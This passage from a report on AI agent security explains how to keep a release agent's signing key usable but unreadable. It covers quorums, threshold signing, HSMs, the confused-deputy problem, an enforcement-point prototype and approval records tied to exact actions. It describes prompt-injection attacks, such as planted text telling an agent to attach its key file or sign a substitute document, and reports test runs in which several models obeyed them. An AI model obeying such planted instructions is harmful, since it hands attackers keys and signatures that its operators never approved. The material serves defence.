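2. The coordinator sends every device the message and all the commitments. Each device returns a share of the signature, and the coordinator adds the shares together.

The small example above shows why this works. A Schnorr signature, the type that FROST produces, contains the number r + c × s, where s is the private key, r is a one-time random number and c is a number calculated partly from the message. Suppose managers 1 and 3 are signing. They could recover the secret as a weighted sum of their shares:

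7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71 = 5 modulo 11

The weights 7 and 5 depend only on which managers take part. Manager 1's device multiplies its share by its weight and by c, which gives 56c, or 1c modulo 11. It sends r1 + 1c. Manager 3's device similarly sends r3 + 4c. The coordinator adds these to get (r1 + r3) + 5c, the number that someone with the whole key would have produced, and neither share has left its device. The random numbers hide the shares, so a device must never use them twice. If it does, other participants may be able to recover the key. (FROST builds each r from two random numbers, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes.)

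The finished signature looks as if one person made it. The coordinator can identify the holders it asked to sign, and it can check each signature share against a public value for that holder to find any device that sent a bad share. A participant who refuses to sign can halt the attempt, and the coordinator then has to start again with someone else.

In threshold signing, the whole key never exists in one place if the holders generate their shares jointly. People often describe the method as if this were always true, but a trusted dealer can instead create the key and split it, and the dealer's computer then holds all of it for a time. Connolly and colleagues leave the choice between the two to whoever deploys the system.

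An attacker who controls the coordinator and k − 1 of the holders can't forge a signature. But the coordinator chooses the message, so it can ask honest holders to sign something harmful. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each device validate the message, so that holders don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". If the release agent acts as coordinator and the managers' phones sign whatever arrives, the agent can get a valid signature from two phones without any manager's approval.

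| | Separate signatures | Shamir's scheme with a rebuilt key | Threshold signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can tell which people took part | Anyone with the public keys | The device that rebuilds the key, if it keeps a record | The coordinator, if it keeps a record |
| Where the whole key exists | There is no single key | On the dealer's computer at the start, and on the device at each signing | Nowhere, or once on a dealer's computer |
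| Likely points of attack | k holders' devices, or the verifier's list | The device that rebuilds the key | k holders' devices, or the message the coordinator sends them |
| What the verifier must support | Counting signatures from different people | An ordinary signature | An ordinary Schnorr signature, in the case of FROST |

Separate signatures are probably the best choice for approving an agent's releases, provided the verifier can count them, because they give the company a record of who agreed. Threshold signing makes more sense where one key controls something valuable and the verifier expects one signature, as with cryptocurrency. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that whoever holds a cryptocurrency private key directly controls the assets, which has pushed custodians towards threshold and multi-party signing.

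### Choosing k and n

Suppose a group holds n keys and needs k of them to act. Over some period, an attacker steals each key with probability p and its holder loses it with probability q, independently of the other keys. The attacker succeeds by stealing at least k keys. The group can no longer act once n − k + 1 keys are missing, because fewer than k remain.

P(theft) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

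P(loss) = Σ C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i), summed from i = n − k + 1 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. For a 2-of-3 rule with p = 5%, the theft formula gives 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%. The table uses 5% for both p and q as an illustration, not a measured rate. The last column adds a 1% chance that a single event defeats every holder at once.

| Rule | Theft | Loss | Theft with a 1% common cause |
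|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.4% | under 0.001% | 1.4% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1.0% |

If a key is split among several people and every share is needed to recover it, a thief must steal them all, but losing one makes the key unrecoverable. Shamir suggested n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of shares and k is the number needed. The 2-of-3 and 4-of-7 rules follow this formula, which protects equally against theft and loss because it takes k stolen shares to expose the key and k lost shares to make it unrecoverable. A 3-of-7 rule, like the one for the DNS root's smart cards, favours availability, and the safes and escorts used there add protection against theft.

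In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, could not obtain the result of its own election because a trustee had irretrievably lost a private key. The IACR had used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots, and had divided the ability to decrypt the tally among three trustees under a 3-of-3 rule, which required all of them to take part. The IACR explained in a statement, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), that it required all three so that no two could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes.

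The IACR voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. It also adopted a 2-of-3 rule and wrote clearer procedures for trustees, and the trustee who had lost the key resigned. Two trustees can now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. On the table's assumptions, the change raises the chance of theft from 0.01% to 0.7% and cuts the chance of loss from 14% to 0.7%. That looks like a good trade for a learned society. The cryptographers presumably knew the arithmetic beforehand, and heise online observed in *WTF* that they had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

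Losing a quorum matters less for the release managers, because the company can use its root key to name replacements. There is no higher key for replacing the root key's holders, so the root key needs more spare holders than the keys below it.

The common-cause column matters most in practice. If one event hands the attacker enough approvals with probability c, the total chance of theft is:

c + (1 − c) × P(theft)

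For a 3-of-7 rule, this probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00376 = 0.0137, or about 1.4%, and the common cause accounts for nearly three-quarters of it. Adding an eighth or ninth manager can't bring the total below 1%. The plainest example of a common cause is a shared approval screen. An attacker who controls it can show all seven managers a harmless release while they sign a harmful one, much as in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Other examples are a flaw in the phone model that everybody uses, or a single IT administrator who can reset every manager's login. A company with a 2-of-3 rule would usually gain more from giving its managers separate ways to view a release than from recruiting more managers.

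Loss can have common causes too. Seven keys in one office safe don't survive a fire any better than one does.

### Who counts as the second person

Many software companies require one person to write each change and another to review it. If an engineer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, two names appear on the record even though only one person was involved.

GitHub, a site where companies store source code and review changes to it, restricts whose approval counts for changes made by Copilot, its coding agent. Copilot submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before someone merges it into the program. A company can require a certain number of approvals before merging. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that the approval of the person whose review Copilot requests doesn't count towards that number, and another reviewer must approve.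 A fuller wording from GitHub applies the rule to whoever asked Copilot for the change. That person may still approve it, but someone else must approve it too.

GitHub treats an engineer and the agent acting for them as one party. This seems right, because the engineer chose the task and wrote the instructions, and is poorly placed to notice mistakes in them. But the rule applies only where a company requires approvals. It also checks only accounts, so it can't detect when the second engineer's approval came from an agent using that engineer's login.

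Since September 2026, the second reviewer on GitHub needn't be a person. GitHub now lets administrators count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new changes to a pull request cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent.

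The September announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot may approve its own agent's changes as well as review them. If it may, an engineer working in a repository that requires one approval could ask for a change, and Copilot could write and approve it without a second person seeing it. An administrator can avoid this by leaving the feature off. Requiring two approvals should also work, since Copilot can supply only one and the engineer who asked for the change can't supply the other.

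Giving an agent one of the keys in a quorum reduces the number of people an attacker needs. If a release requires k of n keys and agents hold a of them, an attacker who controls all of those agents needs only k − a people. Under a 2-of-3 rule, that means one manager if agents hold one key and nobody if they hold two. The operator should therefore set the number of people separately, for example by requiring the agent's signature and those of two managers who didn't ask for the release. One EU rule, on biometric identification, avoids ambiguity about whether an agent counts by requiring two natural persons.

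### Why two copies of one model are not two parties

It is tempting to have one agent prepare a payment and a second agent approve it. If each wrongly accepts a fraudulent invoice with probability e, the chance that both do is:

P(both) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. With e = 5%, the chance that both fail is 0.25% when ρ = 0, 2.6% when ρ = 0.5, and 5% when ρ = 1, which is the same as with one agent.

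Two copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers that training produced. Given the same invoice, their outputs differ only because of their prompts, the other text they have read and randomness in how the software picks words. Giving one copy the role of a sceptical auditor may lower ρ somewhat, but the operator would have to measure the effect. An average error rate also understates the risk from an attacker, who can rewrite an invoice until a copy of the model accepts it and then send that version. For that invoice, e may be close to 100% for both agents.

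Different models probably do better. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) tested two models as robot planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, by giving them false instructions that changed an authorised task, such as a new delivery address. The models followed the false instruction in 109 of 240 trials, but they differed sharply in how often they did so and for which kinds of attack. This suggests that their errors are at least partly independent. The result is preliminary, because both models are well behind the best current ones and separate failure rates don't show how often both would follow the same false instruction. A simple program that compared each proposed action with the task the operator had signed rejected all 109.

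Independence also requires control by different people. One supplier can update both copies overnight, and anyone who takes over the company's account with that supplier controls both. Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". Two copies that share the goal of getting the bills paid have no conflicting interests to make one check the other.

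A second agent can still be useful as a reviewer that can block an action but not approve one. If it accepts a bad invoice, the invoice still needs the finance manager's approval. If it refuses a good one, the company loses some time.

### Collusion

A quorum means a dishonest person needs accomplices. In Shamir's cheque example, an unfaithful executive needs at least two, and having to recruit them is a deterrent because either might report the approach. The binomial formula probably underestimates how often people collude, since it treats each person's dishonesty as unrelated to everyone else's. People persuade each other, and some have power over others. If the finance director decides the deputy's bonus, requiring both to approve a payment may add little to the director's approval alone.

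Shamir also described a version with unequal shares, in which the president holds three, each vice-president two and each executive one, and any three shares are enough to sign a cheque. This is convenient, but it lets the president, or anyone who steals the president's card, sign alone. A company that wants protection against its own senior people should give each holder one share and choose holders who don't report to one another.

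Cryptography can do little to stop approvers from misusing their own keys. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker can't reach an approval threshold without the required keys, but approvers who collude already have those keys. Separate signatures at least record who agreed, which makes colluders easier to find afterwards.

Requiring k of n holders to approve a decision restrains colluders, but it also lets any n − k + 1 holders block the decision. That is five people under a 3-of-7 rule and one under 3-of-3. Shamir warned that individual vetoes can paralyse a group.

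### Waiting for people

Each additional approver adds delay, which operators notice long before a risk that hasn't yet materialised. For example, when Copilot submits a change, GitHub by default doesn't run the repository's automated workflows, such as tests, until a person clicks a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledged that this slows down checking Copilot's code, and introduced a setting that lets administrators remove the step. GitHub warns that without the approval step, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets.

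Naming more people than the rule requires shortens the wait for approval. Suppose each manager answers within an hour with probability 80%, independently. Two approvals then arrive within the hour 64% of the time under a 2-of-2 rule, about 90% under 2-of-3 and about 99% under 2-of-5. But each extra manager is another target. With the 5% figure used earlier, the chance of theft rises from 0.7% for 2-of-3 to 2.3% for 2-of-5. Independence also fails on public holidays, when everyone is away together, so adding managers in other countries helps more than adding them in the same office.

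The company can also set a larger quorum for actions that could do more harm. A test version might need approval from one manager, a release to customers from two, and a change to the root key from three. One person should be able to stop the agent at any hour, but restarting it should take two. Someone who steals a single manager's key could then halt releases for a night but could not publish anything.

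## Letting an agent use a signing key it cannot read

Even where managers must approve every release, the release agent usually needs its own signing key, whether for test versions, for the source code changes it submits or for its part in a quorum. The simplest way to provide one is to put it in a file or in memory that the agent's programs can read. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that many frameworks guide developers to store keys unencrypted in environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a running program. An audit of a fleet of healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* (2026) found keys in start-up scripts, in the agents' working folders and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

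An agent that can read a key can disclose it as well as use it, as Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal*. An attacker can cause it to do so through prompt injection, by planting text that the model reads and treats as an instruction. For example, the attacker might email the release agent an instruction to attach the key file to its reply. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) report in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that, early in 2026, an email injection extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes.

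Keeping the key in an encrypted vault helps only partly. A program that needs the key must get it from the vault, so the key sits temporarily in ordinary memory, and anyone who can copy that memory can recover it. It is better for a separate program to hold the key and use it on the agent's behalf. The system in *Caging the Agents* does this for the keys that outside services require. The agent sends a request without a key, and a neighbouring program adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. A hardware security module (HSM) does much the same for signatures, and protects the key better because the key never enters the computer's memory.

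### What an HSM prevents

Programs usually communicate with an HSM through PKCS #11, an industry-standard interface. A program logs in, often with a PIN, and opens a session. When it sends a file's hash for signing, it refers to the key by a handle, a number that identifies the key without containing any of it. OASIS (2025), which maintains the standard, explains that an owner can mark a key "unextractable". The device then won't release the key even in encrypted form, and nobody can reverse the marking. This works best for a key that the device generated, since copies of an imported key may remain elsewhere.

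A thief who copies an ordinary key can sign files unseen on any computer until verifiers stop accepting the key. If the key is in a hardware security module (HSM), an intruder who takes over the agent must send each request to the device, where the company can record it. The company can also end the misuse by closing the session, although signatures already made stay valid until someone revokes them.

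The HSM does not check whether a request makes sense. Under PKCS #11, a user who has logged in may perform any cryptographic operation the device supports. A login also covers all of an application's sessions with the device, so a malicious tool running inside the agent's process wouldn't need the PIN. OASIS warns that a rogue program could change other programs' commands on their way to the device.

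Adobe suffered an attack of this kind in 2012. Intruders got into one of its machines and moved from there to a build server, a computer that turns source code into finished programs. They then asked Adobe's signing service to sign their own files, using the same protocol as legitimate builds. Adobe confirmed in a statement, quoted by Esler (2012) in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, that the private key had not left the HSM. The build server could only request signatures from the signing system, but the intruders needed no other access to it.

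Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) lists three signed files that made up two malicious tools, one of which extracted password hashes from Windows. The signatures dated from 25 and 26 July, and Adobe revoked the certificate on 4 October, 71 days after the first signature. The revocation covered everything signed after 10 July, so Adobe also had to reissue its own affected products. CRN's *Adobe Signing Certificates Commandeered For Malicious Utilities* reports that people double-checked every file Adobe signed for a while afterwards.

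The release agent is in the same position as that build server, but an attacker may be able to manipulate it just by sending it a document, without breaking into it.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) is the standard account of this kind of failure. It concerns Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so Tymshare's engineers let it write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

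A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was acting with both the customer's authority and its own, and only its own covered the billing file. It should have used only the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. Hardy called a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf.

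The obvious fixes had drawbacks. The compiler could have blocked output to its home directory, but some customers might have had a legitimate reason to put files there. It could have blocked the billing file by name, but someone would have had to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. Tymshare did add a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

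Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. Under this scheme, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. The ticket both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. A customer with no right to change the billing file has no ticket for it to give the compiler.

An agent can cause a signing service to sign files the operator never wanted signed. The service has the authority to use the key, and it signs whatever arrives through a valid session. The agent has the operator's authority to make requests, but it also reads text written by strangers. If an invoice or bug report contains a planted instruction to sign some other file, and the agent follows it, the service cannot distinguish that request from one the operator wanted.

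Language models make this harder to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can make a database treat a customer's input strictly as data, but a model receives instructions and data as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and he advises designers to constrain the system's actions with fixed rules outside the model. He also passes on a stricter suggestion, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A release agent would then lose its signing rights whenever it opened a public bug report, which is safe but would rule out much useful work.

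Even capabilities are less effective here than they were for the compiler. If the agent holds capabilities to sign two files, planted text may still lead it to sign the wrong one. A capability is safest when it covers only one file.

### The checks between the agent and the key

Sambrook and Sovio at Huawei built a prototype of this kind. The agent sends signing requests to an enforcement point, the only component that can use the HSM. Each request goes through six stages.

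1. Registration. Before the agent runs, the operator registers its public key and a list of the operations it may request. Unregistered programs can't open a session.
2. Session. The agent and the enforcement point agree on a fresh encryption key and open a short-lived session. The session's token records the agent's identity, its permitted operations, a signature quota, an expiry time and the exact wording of the user's request. The agent can't change any of these.
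3. Fixed checks. The enforcement point refuses any operation that isn't on the list and any request over the quota. If the operator has registered a file's hash, it also refuses to sign anything else.
4. Judge model. A second language model compares the user's original request with the action the agent wants to take. It approves, blocks or reports that it is unsure.
5. A person. If the judge model is unsure, if the agent has fetched a web page during the session, or if the operator registered no hash, a person must approve the request. If nobody answers in time, the enforcement point refuses it.
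6. Hardware. The HSM signs, and the agent receives only the signature.

The hash check is the most important part. Before the agent reads any outside text, the operator computes the hash of the file to be signed and registers it, using a command that is not among the agent's tools. When the agent later submits a file, the enforcement point applies one rule:

sign only if H(submitted file) = registered hash

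This closely resembles Hardy's ticket, because one registration both identifies the file and permits the signature. The wording of an invoice cannot affect the comparison, which takes less than a millisecond.

Remote signing services for human customers already had something similar. The provider keeps a customer's key and signs documents when the customer authorises it. The Cloud Signature Consortium's (2025) standard for these services lets the provider link each authorisation to the hashes of the documents concerned, and requires the provider to state the maximum number of signatures that one authorisation can cover. The link to the hashes is optional and off by default, so anyone adapting such a service for an agent should check that setting first.

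The Cloud Signature Consortium's standard lets one authorisation cover several documents. But Sambrook and Sovio's prototype holds only one hash at a time, and each new registration replaces the last. They chose this limit because an old entry left in a batch would give an attacker another file to substitute. An agent with ten files to sign therefore needs ten registrations, one after another.

The quota offers limited protection because it applies only to a single session. In the experiments, each session allowed 15 signatures and lasted 300 seconds. A day contains 288 such periods, so if the system opened a new session whenever one expired, the agent could obtain 15 × 288 = 4,320 signatures a day. An operator should therefore add a daily limit. Even then, a quota mainly prevents bulk misuse, whereas the intruders at Adobe needed only three signatures.

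The judge model sees the name of the operation, the file's name and size, part of the file's hash, and a note of whether the session has been exposed to outside text. It doesn't see the file's contents, so text planted in the file can't influence it, but it also can't detect harmful code there. Planted text can still influence the file name, which the agent supplies.

### A reviewed patch and an unwritten fix

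Sambrook and Sovio follow two tasks through the prototype.

In one case, an engineer has reviewed a patch (a set of changes to source code) and asks the agent to apply and commit it exactly as written. Because the contents are known, the engineer registers the patch's hash before the agent starts. If a planted instruction in the project's files leads the agent to submit something else, the hashes differ and the enforcement point refuses the request. If the agent submits the right patch, the HSM can sign it without further human approval.

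In the other case, the engineer asks the agent to find a bug, fix it and commit the result. The fix doesn't exist yet, so nobody can register its hash. The enforcement point can still confirm that committing code is a permitted operation and that the quota hasn't been used up. The judge model may block a request that is clearly unrelated to the task. Any request that isn't blocked goes to a person, who must decide whether to sign this particular fix. The next section covers what that person should see.

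A commit in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, includes the time it was made, so its full hash can't be known in advance, even when every line of the patch has been reviewed. The prototype avoids this problem by signing only the state of the files and the commit message. Git's own tools won't recognise that signature, and an operator would have to do further work before relying on it.

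If the fix hasn't been written yet, an operator could split the job in two so that an engineer reviews the fix before it is signed. The agent writes the fix in a session without permission to sign. An engineer reviews the resulting file and registers its hash, and a new session then signs only that file. The engineer has just as much to read, but the signature can apply only to the version they reviewed.

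The release agent's own updates are slightly awkward because the engineers know the source code in advance but not the hash of the program the agent will build from it. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file, the engineers can build the update on a separate machine and register its hash. Otherwise a person has to approve each finished file.

### What the experiments found

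Sambrook and Sovio tested the prototype with injection text from AgentDojo, a public collection of attacks on agents. They combined three ordinary signing tasks with four attacks to make 12 scenarios. They ran each scenario four times on each of three models, both with and without the checks, for 144 trials in each condition. They prompted the models to follow all instructions, including those from tools, so that the results would reflect the checks and not the models' own caution.

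Two of the attacks tried to get a different document signed in place of the right one. Another tried to get an extra document signed before the main task, and the last tried to get the agent to read out the private key. The table shows how many attacks succeeded without the checks, calculated from the paper's totals.

| Model | Signed a substitute | Signed an extra document first | Revealed the key | All attacks |
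|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 48 (14.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 48 (22.9%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 48 (16.7%) |
| Total | 16 of 72 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 26 of 144 (18.1%) |

With the checks on and the right hash registered beforehand, no attack succeeded in 144 trials.

The results without the checks are more informative. In those runs, 18 of 108 signing attacks produced a wrong signature, even though the agent was using the keystore and had no access to the key. This is direct evidence for the confused deputy argument. Successful attacks on the key were bound to fall to zero, because the test compared an agent that had a readable key file with one that had no such file.

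None of the signing attacks succeeded, but this result was also almost certain in advance. Once the operator has registered a hash, a different file fails the comparison whatever the model does. The trials therefore mostly confirm that the software works as designed, and don't measure how well agents resist attack. Sambrook and Sovio give an upper limit of 2.6% for the true success rate, at 95% confidence. They treat all 144 trials as independent, although each combination of scenario and model was run four times with the model's randomness set to zero. Counting each combination once would give 36 cases and an upper limit of 9.6%.

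They left a fourth model, Minimax-M27, out of the totals because it followed the injected instruction only once in 48 trials even without the checks. So a cautious model can prevent many of the same attacks as the checks. They argue that an operator can't count on a model's caution, and their own data offer some support. In an earlier run through a different hosting service, the rate for gpt-oss-120b was 21.7% instead of 14.6%, and a different attack succeeded most often.

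Tool poisoning, in which the planted text is in a tool's description that the agent reads before using the tool, gave similar results. With a registered hash, none of 27 attempts succeeded. Without a registered hash or a human approval requirement, two of the models signed the attacker's document, one in 26 of 30 trials and the other in all 30. When the enforcement point required human approval, neither model signed it in any trial.

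That last result involved no human approver. The enforcement point sent each request for approval, nobody answered, and it refused the request when time ran out. In the tests of harmless tasks, the software approved such requests automatically, and the checks blocked none of the 20 tasks that the models attempted. The experiments therefore show only that requests reach the human stage, not whether a real approver would refuse the bad ones.

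The judge model was unreliable. In a separate test with the human stage switched off, it blocked none of the substitute documents in the 60 trials where they looked plausible, though it did block substitutes that were obviously unrelated to the task. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no guarantee should depend on this model. They keep it because it can reject crude attacks without interrupting anyone. That seems a fair use, provided that approvers don't take the model's approval as evidence that a request is safe.

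### Speed

Sambrook and Sovio ran most of their tests on SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM. They also measured signing on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers.

| | SoftHSM | TPM chip |
|---|---|---|
| One request, fixed checks only | about 0.01 seconds | about 0.35 seconds |
| One request, with the judge model | about 1.1 seconds | about 1.4 seconds |
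| Twenty agents at once, fixed checks only | 0.17 seconds on average | 31 seconds on average, with 67 of 100 requests failing |
| Twenty agents at once, with the judge model | 24 seconds on average | not measured |

The judge model ran as a single copy on one graphics card and handled fewer than one request a second, however many agents were waiting. With the TPM, the chip was the bottleneck. Requests queued for so long that the 300-second sessions expired, which produced errors that looked like refused permissions. These failures were safe because the enforcement point signed nothing it shouldn't have, but they could delay an urgent fix.

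These delays wouldn't matter for a release agent that signs twenty files a day, but they would for a service that signs thousands of login tokens an hour. Sambrook and Sovio say their design isn't meant for that kind of service.

### Gaps in the prototype

SoftHSM keeps its keys in software, so it doesn't provide the physical protection that the design relies on. The prototype also passed its functional tests on the TPM, but Sambrook and Sovio did not repeat the attacks there. They reasonably expect the fixed checks to produce the same results on any device. The claim that the key can't leave the device depends on its manufacturer, and these experiments don't test it.

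The checks are useless if the agent can bypass them and still use the key. Engineers can set up Git to sign commits by contacting the HSM directly, which is convenient for them. If the agent can run commands on a computer set up this way, and the same key is available there, it can sign a commit without going through the enforcement point. Sambrook and Sovio tell operators to create separate keys for people and agents, and to keep direct HSM signing off any machine the agent can reach.

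The system can also lose track of which sessions contain outside text. The prototype marks a session when the agent fetches a web page, but it doesn't mark files. If an agent could save the page to a file and read it in a later session, the text would look like the company's own. The prototype's agent can't do this because it has no tool for writing files. Most coding agents need such a tool, so an operator would have to mark the files as well.

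The prototype's log has no tamper evidence. Someone who gained control of the machine could delete the entries for the signatures they had obtained. The usual remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An intruder could still rebuild the whole chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to another machine.

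Sambrook and Sovio also assume that nobody has compromised the operating system, which is a big assumption if the agent can run commands on the computer that hosts the checks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an enforcement point separated from the agent's machine by a security boundary. The rules, keys and other secrets stay on the enforcement point's side, and the agent has no credentials to read or change them. The enforcement point adds each decision to a chained log before any action takes effect. An operator would do well to combine this separation with the registered hash.

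### How much the operator can fix beforehand

Sambrook and Sovio point out that the less the operator specifies in advance, the more the guarantee depends on asking a person. If the operator has registered the exact file, a simple comparison is enough. If the operator has described only a task, such as fixing a bug or signing whatever in the inbox needs a signature, the fixed checks can confirm the type of operation but not the contents, so a person has to decide.

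The paper compares its design with a simpler one in which a person approves every signature. It concedes that for tasks with no registered hash, both designs require about the same number of approvals, except that the judge model filters out crude attacks. The design saves approvals on tasks whose hash the operator has registered, which the paper describes as needing no human interaction. That is true while the agent runs, but someone has to review the file first. The design moves this review to an earlier, calmer moment, before the agent has read anything hostile. A script that registered hashes automatically would skip the review.

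A person can fix some details of an action in advance and leave others open. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes mandates that a person signs to set an agent's limits, along with human approval of individual actions. Sambrook and Sovio suggest that operators could commit to a payment's amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice. This would only partly work for the release agent's cloud bills, because the company knows the supplier's account in advance but usually learns the amount from the invoice. The finance manager can fix the account and set a maximum. A false invoice could still lead the company to overpay, up to that maximum, but the money would go to the supplier's account.

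## Tying an approval to the exact action

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, using an approval that Bybit's own staff had given. The money was in a cold wallet, whose keys the company kept offline. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), at least three authorised people had to sign before the wallet carried out a transaction. They signed with hardware devices that held the keys. The quorum and the signatures worked correctly, but the signers had approved something other than what their screens showed.

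### What Bybit's signers saw and what they signed

Bybit managed the wallet through a web page run by another company, Safe. The page showed the signers a routine transfer from the cold wallet to one of Bybit's internet-connected wallets. Attackers had altered the page so that it sent a different transaction to the signers' devices. That transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' own, so they could then empty the wallet without further signatures.

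Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said afterwards that the web address had looked normal when he checked it, according to Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Says $1.4B ETH Hack May Stem From Safe Wallet Compromise*. The check couldn't help because the page was real but its contents had been altered.

The devices received the true transaction, so the signers had a last chance to notice the problem. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator who said that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the devices. Rivas and colleagues show that even a careful signer would have had little to go on. Some devices can't display this kind of transaction and ask the user to sign blind. Others would have shown an unfamiliar address, a long string of code, and an operation type of 1 where an ordinary transfer has 0. Even the operation type wasn't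 a clear warning, because Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of type 1 a month earlier.

The security firm Trail of Bits recommends a check that doesn't require anyone to read code. In Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, a separate, secure computer calculates the hash of the intended transaction, and each signer compares it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware device. At Bybit the two would have differed:

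H(transfer shown on the web page) ≠ H(transaction sent to the device)

The comparison works only if the separate computer gets the transfer details from a source that the attackers haven't changed. Trail of Bits had no inside knowledge of Bybit's procedures, so it could only presume that the signers had no such check.

A fixed rule would have required even less of the signers. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against the company's policies. A policy that this wallet may only send money to Bybit's other wallets would have ruled out a change of control. However, the wallet accepted any transaction with enough valid signatures, whoever submitted it, and the attackers submitted this one themselves. So the service would have had to check the transaction before the devices signed it, or the wallet itself would have had to apply the rule.

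### The approval record

For the release agent, the equivalent danger is that a manager approves one update and the agent publishes another. The company can prevent this by making every approval a signed record that fully describes one action, and having the enforcement point refuse any action that differs from the record. The table shows such a record for an update, and uses a payment as the example where an amount matters.

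| Field | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action, in a fixed format | "Publish a release" | Substitution: the agent uses permission to test a program as permission to publish it |
| Target | The accounting program, on the customers' download server | Substitution: the agent publishes to customers what the manager meant for testers |
| Amount | $24,600, for a payment | Substitution: the agent pays the right supplier the wrong sum |
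| Hash of the content | The hash of the finished update | Alteration: someone changes the file between approval and publication |
| Version of the permission rules | Version 37 | Alteration: someone changes the rules on which the manager was relying |
| One-time number | A random number that the enforcement point chose | Replay: the agent pays the same bill twice on one approval |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | Late use: the agent publishes a version weeks later, after engineers have found a security hole in it |
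| Approver's signature | Made with the manager's key, over all the other fields | Substitution: the agent writes the record itself, or edits a genuine one |

In symbols:

record = (action, target, amount, H(content), rules version, one-time number, expiry)

signature = Sign(manager's private key, H(record))

The rules version is the field designers are most likely to leave out. Suppose the rules send every update to only 1% of customers on its first day, and the manager approves a risky update partly for that reason. If someone then removes the 1% limit, the same approval would release the update to everyone. If the record includes the version number, the enforcement point detects that the rules have changed and sends the update back to the manager for approval.

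Payments need more detail than the table shows, since $24,600 and ¥24,600 are very different sums. *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the identity company ChainIT (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), lists the payer, source account, currency, payment network and fees among the things the hash should cover. It also describes a familiar failure that has nothing to do with AI, in which two people approve a batch of bank payments on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends.

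#### Why the format has to be fixed

A hash is computed from the exact characters in a request, so the same amount written in two ways produces two hashes. If one program writes 24600 and another writes 24600.0, the enforcement point refuses a valid approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports this problem in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has a documented quirk in how it writes decimal numbers. Three of the paper's five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a verifier written in another programming language. This is inconvenient but safe, because a mismatch leads to a refusal.

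If two different actions are encoded as the same string, a signature on one is also valid for the other. This can happen when a program joins fields without separators. A payment of 3400 to supplier 12 becomes "123400", and so does a payment of 400 to supplier 123. A format that labels every field avoids this.

A fixed format should also reject unrecognised fields. In one attack that Kodathala and colleagues tried, a payment has two amounts, 10,000 and −10,000, so that a check that adds them gets zero. Their prototype allows only one amount and one currency per request and never adds amounts.

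#### Using the record

When the agent asks to publish, the enforcement point works through the record in order.

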